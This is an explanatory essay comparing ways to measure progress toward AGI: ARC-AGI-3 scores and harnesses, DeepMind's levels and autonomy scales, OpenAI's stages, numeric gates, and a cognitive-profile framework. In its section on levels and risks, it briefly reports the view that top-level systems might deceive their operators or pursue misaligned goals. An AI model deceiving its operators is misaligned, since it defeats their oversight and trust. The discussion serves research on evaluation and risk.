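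There was a good reason to exclude harnesses built for the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's adapter, by contrast, satisfies the rule Chollet stated before Astra's release. It is also closer to what the human players had, since people don't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too. That is a reasonable extra demand, but not a reason to dismiss the 99.9% score.

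However, the common comparison of that figure with Sol's 7.8% was misleading. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

### The argument in September

On 3 September Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Brockman also said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Huang said that "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester, Marcus responded within hours, calling Huang's claim an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

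TNW's claim that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score goes further than the record supports. The score was the most striking evidence available that week, but neither man had committed to using it as a criterion for AGI.

ARC Prize was in a more awkward position because it defines AGI by human efficiency in learning and had just measured such efficiency in a machine. In its report, it called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and said in the same sentence that it was not claiming AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general".

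A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with older proposals. One was the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. For that test too, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Astra's available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while Astra scored 57.2% on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools.

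### Why a pass was not enough

The main difficulty comes from Chollet's own formula, whose denominator includes all of a system's relevant experience. The test counts only the moves made within a game and leaves out what the model learned in training. If a developer had trained a model on a million similar games, the model might need few moves in a new one, and no one could tell from the score whether this came from that training or from a talent for learning.

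ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to the first two tests. While reasoning about an ARC-AGI-2 task, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code linking numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data. A developer could also have a model invent tasks in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. ARC Prize responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

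It is unclear how well that worked. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was in development after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tried it on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Greg Kamradt, who helped to build ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 5 had also done worse than its predecessor on some ARC games despite being far ahead overall. Ning later agreed that there were broader gains on Witness, though they were far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. The rise in scores seems most likely to reflect real improvement,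 plus an extra gain on the kind of task that everyone was watching.

Astra's other results fit this account. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced. An index made of many tests can fail to measure a new ability, and harder tasks were added to this index the following day. Still, a leap in general learning ability should raise some of the scores in such an index, so the unchanged total is odd.

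The ARC Prize competitions raise a more direct problem for anyone who takes a high score as sufficient for AGI. Entrants may build systems specially for the benchmark, but their solutions must run offline and be published. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, in results announced on 4 December. That is above Astra's score on the standard harness, although the competition uses a different set of games. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% using open-source AI, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nobody thinks a network with only 76 million parameters is a general intelligence, yet one trained from scratch reached 35.69% on that competition's public leaderboard. This is close to the 37.6% that the best commercial model had managed on ARC-AGI-2 a year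 earlier, as ARC Prize then reported.

The games are also narrow. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them changes while the player thinks. ARC Prize gives these limits as a reason for its caution.

### A failed detector or a working gauge?

The case that the test failed starts with what people expected of it. In April, Semafor reported that the foundation's new test would warn when true AGI arrived. Five months later a model scored 99.9%, and the foundation said that AGI had not arrived. A test is of little use as a warning if its makers treat the first passing score as inconclusive.

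ARC Prize can fairly say that it never changed its standard, because it said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. In the spring, Chollet claimed that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, and in September the foundation accepted that it was. But if a test's designers say in advance that a perfect score will not count as AGI, the test cannot settle whether AGI has arrived, however well they build it.

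A low score should be more useful, because a system that cannot learn a simple game fails Chollet's definition. Yet part of the early failure came from the harness. OpenAI's settings appear to have raised Sol's score severalfold without changing the model, so the 7.8% score partly reflected what the software made Sol forget, as well as how well Sol could learn.

The series of three tests works better as a staged indicator. ARC Prize (2025) says ARC-AGI-1 was the only test to pinpoint the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond memorisation. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored about 76% on it then, or over 85% with more computing, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Models that only predicted text, without extended reasoning, had done badly for five years. The claim that no other test pinpointed the change is the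 foundation's own judgment, but ARC-AGI-1 did register a change that turned out to matter.

The three tests also still separate models. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 96.5% on the first test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. Every model in the table that scores above 90% on the third test also scores above 90% on the second. This is roughly what one would expect of staged indicators. The third test alone would hide the difference between Inkling 2 Small and a model that fails all three.

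The ARC-AGI series gives good evidence that AI has advanced but little evidence of how far it still has to go, because the stages have no agreed meaning. Nobody stated beforehand what else a system that passed ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3 would be able to do. The foundation designs each new version around what current models cannot do, so by its own account the gap that the series measures is a moving target by definition. The foundation also guessed wrong about where the next difficulty would lie, as its expectation about action efficiency shows.

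### How long benchmarks last

A benchmark can measure progress only until the best systems reach its ceiling, and for the ARC tests that time has shrunk quickly. The early ARC-AGI-2 score in the table comes from eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score |
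|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | over 85% (December 2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (November 2025) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% (November 2024) | 97.6% on its hardest tier (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 1.3% (March 2025) | 89.2% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

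Models took about five years to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most fifteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and under six months on ARC-AGI-3. These intervals also depend on how hard each test was at the start and how much effort developers put into it, so they are not a clean measure of how fast AI is improving. Ning compares the ARC tests with coding benchmarks, where companies focused on one prominent target after another and models gradually handled a wider range of problems.

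Progress this fast removes much of a staged indicator's advantage over a single test. On the standard harness, the best score was below 1% in May, 7.8% in early July, 30% two weeks later and 62.7% at the start of September. Anyone using the scores as a warning had about eight weeks between the first clear rise and a model that passed the test with its provider's settings.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the test will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Such tasks may be harder to reconcile with the foundation's own criterion, under which AGI arrives when no tasks remain that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Ordinary people found the games in ARC-AGI-3 manageable, but most people seldom invent anything. If ARC-AGI-4 is hard for them too, a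 low AI score will not be evidence that the criterion is unmet, and the foundation will have to say whether it can still find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

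## The case for levels on the way to AGI

A scale of levels is meant to give each stage an agreed meaning, which the ARC-AGI series lacks. Ideally, it also states what people can safely use a system at each level for and what could go wrong. The best-known scale is Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. They published it in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and have since revised it.

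### Six principles and two axes

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing ideas of AGI, from Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** An AGI need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. **Generality and performance.** A chatbot that will attempt any subject but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough.
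3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.** Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but an AGI doesn't need one.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system counts as an AGI if it can do the tasks, even if law or custom keeps anyone from using it.
5. **Ecological validity.** Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score.
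6. **The path, not a single endpoint.** A definition should have levels.

The principles of potential and ecological validity can lead to different ratings of the same system. Morris and colleagues estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 performs at their Expert level, but may be only Competent in practice because most people can't write the prompts needed to get its best work. A forecaster would care about the Expert rating, while a purchaser would care about how the system performs in practice.

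The scale is a table with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there | General systems placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
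| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

Older accounts call Level 4 "Virtuoso", its original name. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence, and Morris and colleagues suggest it might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals.

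### Placing Astra

The general placements date from September 2023, and the revised paper keeps them. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of the time Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have placed a newer model publicly. OpenAI's Astra is a good model to try placing, since people spent much of September 2026 arguing about what it was.

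Astra clearly belongs in the column for general systems, because it can write programs, prove theorems, answer questions on many subjects and play unfamiliar games.

Performance is harder to rate. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put it at Expert or above in mathematics, which removes one of the two weaknesses that kept chatbots at Emerging in 2023. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam can't be converted into a percentile without choosing a group of people to compare it with. A chemist, for example, might do well on the chemistry questions and badly on nearly everything else.

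ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence of Astra's ability to learn new skills. With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed about half as many moves as the human baseline, which is roughly the performance of the median first-time player, so it was at least Competent. With the standard harness, it fell short of the baseline and would presumably be Emerging. There is much less public evidence about whether Astra can remember last week's work or recognise that it needs help.

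The rule requires a given performance on most tasks, though how many tasks count as "most" remains open. Under that rule, Competent looks like the safest rating for Astra, and a case for Expert is possible. Morris and colleagues also call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but they leave open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. Demis Hassabis said in February that models are "kind of frozen" when developers release them, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). If a general system has to retain what it learns after release, Astra might still be only Emerging. Informed people could therefore rate Astra as Emerging, Competent or Expert even if they agreed on every score.

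### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues separate a system's ability from the independence people give it. Their second scale describes how humans and AI divide the work and pairs each arrangement with the kind of AI likely to make it workable.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI likely to make it workable | A risk it brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | – | Existing risks |
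| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging AGI | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to machines |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the human guides it | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
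| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI | Misaligned goals, concentrated power |

Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. A driving test, for example, needs a person to drive even if the car can drive itself. Rating performance and autonomy separately is one of the scheme's best features, because OpenAI's charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. Under the charter, a company could keep a system from being an AGI by requiring a person to approve each step. Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, that requirement would lower the system's autonomy level but not its performance level.

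### Why stages rather than an endpoint

A scale lets people who define AGI differently talk about the same system. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging, Legg's at Competent and the OpenAI charter's at Exceptional. So "AGI is here" and "AGI is years away" could both have been true in 2023 if the speakers meant different levels. The argument over Astra would have been more productive if Brockman and Huang had each named a level.

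The translation is imperfect, though. The charter requires systems to "outperform humans", which could reasonably mean outperforming a typical worker, and that would be Competent rather than Exceptional. The ARC Prize definition fits even less well, because it depends on how much practice a system needs, which a percentile for finished skill does not measure. The level names could also mislead people, because every general chatbot since 2023 is at least an "Emerging AGI" and a press release could easily omit "Emerging".

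Levels also let people attach different risks to different stages. Morris and colleagues expect most harm below the Expert level to come from people misusing AI. At Expert, they expect mass displacement of workers, but also fewer task errors. They think extreme risks are most likely to appear at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A policymaker who prepared only for "AGI" might plan for deception but overlook unemployment. These pairings are informed guesses, and Morris and colleagues say a fuller analysis is needed.

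Governments could also act before anyone had settled what counts as AGI. A retraining programme, for example, could begin when systems reach the Expert level in a given occupation. Officials would need to know which levels systems have reached, so Morris and colleagues want the documentation that developers publish with each model to report its mixture of levels.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might develop after reaching human level, offers a further argument for stages. It concludes that progress may keep accelerating. In that case, the familiar picture of one great change when AGI arrives could be wrong, and a measure that stopped at AGI would be of little use just as progress sped up. The paper also describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. That is a higher bar than Level 5, at least if "better than every human" means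 better than each person individually, so the scale may need another level at the top.

### How far the driving analogy goes

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale for driving automation has six. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise it:

- Level 0: the driver does everything.
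- Level 1: the car has one automated system to assist the driver.
- Level 2: the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over.
- Level 4: the car needs no intervention from a driver under specific conditions.
- Level 5: the car needs no driver under any conditions.

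Autonomous vehicles are an encouraging precedent in one respect, because regulators did not have to wait for a car that could drive anywhere before issuing guidance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that regulation of these vehicles has typically used a single scale of autonomy, with guidance tailored to each level.

The driving levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives, so a Level 4 taxi could have more accidents than a careful person in a Level 2 car. The levels of AGI are almost entirely about how well a system performs, so the counterpart of the driving scale is the autonomy scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use the driving levels this way, adapting them into six levels of autonomy for AI agents, from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. The level numbers don't carry over either, since Morris and colleagues say that a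 Level 5 car would be a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI.

The driving scale has weaknesses that a scale for AGI could inherit. Level 4 covers both a car that can manage a few sunny streets and one that can manage nearly every road in the country, so most of the progress toward full automation could take place within a single level. The label "General" covers a similarly wide range. Level 3 requires someone who has had nothing to do for an hour to be ready to take control, so it isn't obviously safer than Level 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal for AI unless developers tightly limit a system's powers and align it robustly, but people tend to treat a scale's top level as the goal.

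The biggest difference between driving and cognitive work is that driving is one activity. Engineers can list the conditions a car has to cope with, such as snow, darkness and roadworks, but nobody has a comparable list for cognitive work.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented its own scale to employees in July 2024, and Bloomberg obtained it. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as Chatbots, which converse; Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; Agents, which can take actions; Innovators, which help with invention; and Organizations, which can do everything an organisation does. The Edge Singapore adds that executives and other senior leaders drew up the stages, and that an Agent could act for a user over several days. The Decoder reported that OpenAI believed it was about to reach the second stage.

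The scale's present status is unclear. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes a post from later that July in which OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" and promised to share more soon. No fuller official version appears to have followed. OpenAI's leaders still think in steps. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. However, those steps start at roughly the level of capability that would already satisfy most definitions of AGI.

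OpenAI's five published stages contain no metrics, although Fortune (2024) remarked that they might make the company's progress toward AGI look systematic and guided by metrics. The definition of a Reasoner doesn't specify which problems or which humans. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that "agent" still has no widely accepted definition. People use the term for systems that call on software tools, systems that pursue a goal through many steps, and systems that adapt over time. A company with any of these could honestly announce that it had reached the third stage.

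The stages also describe different abilities, such as conversation and invention, rather than different amounts of the same thing, as Competent and Expert do. An AI able to do the work of a whole organisation would exceed any individual, so AGI, on Legg's definition, falls somewhere in the middle of the scale, but the scale doesn't mark where. The scale is a good way to explain the company's plans to its staff, but a poor measure of progress.

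### Finer steps for generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept much of DeepMind's scheme but object to its having only two columns. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and forecasters need to know how general a system is to judge what effect it may have. They propose five levels above zero, and rate four systems:

| Generality level | What the system can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
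| G.2 | Master a group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving cars |
| G.3 | Work across domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work across most human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | None |

This improves on Morris and colleagues' table, which would put AlphaGo and a self-driving car in the same narrow column, although a car has to plan routes, watch for obstacles and obey traffic law. The distinction between G.4 and G.5 is also useful, because much of the disagreement about AGI is about whether "most" is enough.

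Still, the two language models get the same rating for generality, and few people who used both would have called them equally capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture the difference by also rating each system's autonomy, the effect it can have on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Claude scores one level higher on all three. Waymo's cars score higher still on autonomy and effect, despite being less general than either chatbot. Together, the four ratings form a kind of profile, and people who define levels more carefully seem more likely to end up with one.

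The generality levels also give no performance threshold. "Mastery" and "operate successfully" leave evaluators to decide how good is good enough, which DeepMind's percentiles were meant to settle. The obvious remedy is to use the five generality levels as columns in DeepMind's table.

### Numeric gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticises existing ladders for describing levels without making them measurable. Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. It runs from fixed office automation at AAI-0, through self-improving AI at AAI-2 and "baby AGI" at AAI-3, to full AGI at AAI-4 and superintelligence at AAI-5. A system is scored from 0 to 1 on ten axes and must meet a minimum on nine of them. The tenth, control of a robot body, is optional.

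| Axis | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Use of tools | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-revision | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy of beliefs about the world | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Output for its cost | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The AAI levels also set tests that are far more informative than "can take actions". To reach AAI-2, a system must keep improving itself for at least seven days in at least one domain. It must also keep 80% of its baseline performance for a week, without human repairs, while evaluators alter the websites and software it depends on. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool that improves its performance, and the gain must disappear when evaluators remove the tool.

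The numbers are less objective than they look, however. Evaluators calculate the score on each axis from a lower anchor, such as the result of a well-tuned language model, and an upper anchor, such as the result of a team of experts:

axis score = (raw result − lower anchor) ÷ (upper anchor − lower anchor)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose a system gets a raw result of 60 for planning, with a lower anchor of 20 and an upper anchor of 80. Its score is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.7 needed for AAI-3. If the experts had been a little weaker and the upper anchor were 70, the system would score 0.8 and pass. Chojecki wants evaluators to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for a set period so that no one can move them after seeing a result, but the scores would still depend on which experts were chosen.

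The gates also reflect a view of what AGI is. A system that did most professional work superbly but never revised its own methods could not reach even AAI-2. Morris and colleagues would probably rate it Expert or higher if it could learn new skills when taught. Precise thresholds make this disagreement easier to see but cannot resolve it.

No one has used the scale on a real system. Chojecki released no tasks and illustrated the method with invented numbers. The paper does prove that an AAI-3 system will eventually reach AAI-5 under certain conditions, but one condition is that the score on every axis below its threshold keeps rising at or above some fixed rate, which guarantees that it will cross the threshold. The theorem doesn't establish whether real systems improve this way.

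About two weeks after that paper, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) described some of the levels differently. AAI-2 changed from a system that improves itself to a broadly capable assistant with moderate autonomy and a short memory, and sustained self-improvement was now the mark of AAI-4. If the meaning of a level can change within a month in one author's work, it will surely change when companies have an interest in it.

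### Can levels work without a benchmark?

Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark, so anyone who wants to measure anything with their table must first choose the tasks. This is the most serious objection to the table, and it is why Astra has three possible ratings.

Morris and colleagues deliberately did not provide a benchmark. They thought that choosing the tasks would be immensely complex and would need people from several disciplines and organisations, so they set out to clarify first what a benchmark should measure. They would like one that covers language, mathematics, spatial and social reasoning, learning and creativity, and includes open-ended tasks that people have to judge. Since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do, it would be a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks.

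This was a good answer in 2023. It is weaker three years later, when the table's general column still ends with the chatbots of 2023. With a living benchmark, an unchanged system could also drop from Competent in March to Emerging in June because testers had found more of its gaps. Morris and colleagues could fairly reply that the March rating was wrong and the June one is right, but that gives up the fixed criterion that makes a single test attractive.

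Even without a benchmark, the table has some use as a vocabulary. It lets people replace the label "AGI", which others can't check, with a claim they can, such as "Expert at programming, Emerging at remembering".

### Abilities that arrive out of order

A scale is misleading if systems can reach the later stages first. Hassabis gave an example of uneven ability in February, according to Observer: models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

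Morris and colleagues' performance levels avoid the simplest version of this objection, that a system could reach a higher level without meeting a lower one. For any fixed set of tasks, a system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th, so it cannot be Expert without being Competent. It can be Expert at one task and Emerging at another, but Morris and colleagues allow for that by rating tasks separately before giving an overall level.

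OpenAI's stages lack this protection, because a system can invent something without having spent several days acting for a user. DeepMind's autonomy scale reverses the order, with AI that leads scientific discovery at level 4 and fully autonomous agents at level 5. The terms don't match exactly, since OpenAI's agents need not be fully autonomous, but the two laboratories still made nearly opposite guesses about which would come first. By September 2026, OpenAI had both a model that had found a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and products that it called agents, and no one could tell from its scale which stage the company had reached.

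The objection is more serious for the link between levels and risks. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while its overall level was still Emerging, because the overall level describes most tasks and the danger comes from one. Anyone using levels to decide on safeguards would have to look at the ratings for separate tasks and use the overall level only as context.

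Raters must also decide whether to rate a single model or a group of agents. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. A hundred Competent agents might produce Expert work, and by the principle of capabilities over processes, the group should count as one system. But then the rating depends on how many agents someone can afford to run, and the same model could be rated at different levels for two customers. Chojecki deals with this better than most by scoring coordination on a separate axis and comparing a group with a single agent on the same total budget.

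### More thresholds to argue over

Morris and colleagues' scale has five thresholds to dispute, compared with one for a pass-or-fail test. Critics can fairly ask whether this adds to the disagreement instead of settling it. For example, the choice to begin Expert at the 90th percentile rather than the 85th seems to be a matter of convention.

The best reply is that errors on a scale are usually smaller. If people disagree about whether Astra is Competent or Expert, they still agree that it is above Emerging, and a government could plan on that basis. When the only options are "AGI" and "not AGI", a slight disagreement about the evidence can reverse the verdict. Conventional boundaries also do little harm in themselves. Laws that use the age of eighteen work tolerably well, even though a person changes little on the night of an eighteenth birthday.

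This reply holds only while little depends on any one level. The safeguards that Constantin reports Altman and Brockman asking for would apply before each step up, and some companies already tie their own safety rules to levels of risk. At each level, a developer just short of the next one would then have a reason to dispute the percentile, the tasks and the anchors. The two main advantages of levels are therefore in some tension, because the more rules governments and companies attach to levels, the harder people will fight over each boundary.

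## The case for a profile of cognitive abilities

An overall level is a poor guide for buying AI systems or setting safeguards. A hospital that wanted a system to follow patients for several weeks would care about its memory, and a high level earned mainly through mathematics and programming would be little help in choosing one. A cognitive profile scores each ability separately, so the hospital can look up memory. People who disagree about what counts as AGI can use the same profile, because they don't have to agree on whether a system qualifies.

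Some researchers want profiles for diagnosis as well. Burnell and colleagues argue that tests of separate abilities can help explain why a system fails. If it abandons a month-long project halfway through, the cause could be poor planning, poor memory or a failure to notice its own mistakes, and developers would need to know which. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by an entrant in DeepMind's benchmark contest, adds that most general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so nobody can tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

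Separate scores can also show when a system uses one ability to make up for lacking another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, programmers often paste a whole codebase into a model's context window (the text it can process at once) because the model can't remember the code from last week. The model then seems to know the project, but this method is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

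### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues' framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, draws its list of abilities from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The examples in the table are illustrations, not official test items.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | Telling two speakers apart |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Moving a mouse pointer to a button |
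| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring irrelevant details in a long report |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Working out what follows from a set of rules |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Noticing that an answer is probably wrong |
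| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and flexibility | Dropping a plan when the goal changes |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Repairing a faulty program |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well | Recognising a polite refusal |

The first eight are the building blocks. Problem solving and social cognition are composites, which Burnell and colleagues include because a system could do well on each building block and still be bad at using them together.

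Some of the boundaries between abilities are hard to test. If a system is corrected on Monday and repeats the mistake on Friday, it may have failed to learn the correction, or it may have learned it and then forgotten it. A test given only on Friday can't show whether the failure was one of learning or memory.

The framework leaves out several things that a buyer or regulator would want to know. It leaves out speed, which matters in a self-driving car but depends partly on hardware and network connections. It also leaves out creativity, which is difficult to isolate, although the faculties cover some of its components, such as flexible thinking. Burnell and colleagues also set aside a system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks. Even a perfect profile would therefore not show that a system was safe to use.

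### From test results to a profile

The protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

Each task should target a particular ability, so that evaluators can tell why a system failed. Evaluators should keep the tasks private so that no system can train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range in difficulty from what people find easy to the limit of human ability. They should also vary in format, since a high score might reflect skill at multiple-choice questions rather than at reasoning.

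Burnell and colleagues illustrate the results with three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle in some real situations. The second beats the median on all ten faculties, and they expect it to do well in many situations. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten according to the text, but the illustration's caption describes it as beating the best person in the sample. In a footnote, they explain that they hesitate to require beating the best person because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. One exceptional participant could raise the human maximum considerably without much affecting the 99th percentile of a large sample.

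They do not call any of the three an AGI. They also want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because a model's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

### What the contest produced

Good tests already existed for some faculties, but others had large gaps, and many of the best tests were public. DeepMind therefore ran a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants would have from 17 March to 16 April to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with four grand prizes of $25,000 and two prizes of $10,000 in each of the five tracks.

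One of the grand prizes went to GAUGE. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), the test measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when unsure, and whether the two are connected. Its designers tried it on eight models, using questions on mathematics, logic and facts. A model could report that it was only 40% sure of an answer and still act on it, which an ordinary accuracy test would not detect.

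Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, uses simple games whose goals or rules may change partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes a game in which the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. In one run, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building. In another game, Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, but spent about ten more turns retesting the worse ones and committed to the winning one only when the rules were about to reverse.

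These failures are far more specific than a low score for "planning". But Turn Bench falls well short of the second stage of DeepMind's protocol, which calls for a large human sample. Five people tried the more difficult set of games and found it trivial, which suggests that the games are easy for people, but five is too small a sample to calculate percentiles.

*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, shows why the human sample is necessary. The best of the seven models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58, and the worst scored 0.30. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but without people's scores on the same items, no one can tell whether most adults would score higher or lower than 0.58.

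The judging also attracted criticism. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that users of the forum Hacker News called one of the grand-prize entries "blatant AI slop". This is weak evidence against the contest, because the article doesn't name the entry or examine what was wrong with it, and an AI-written entry could still contain a good test.

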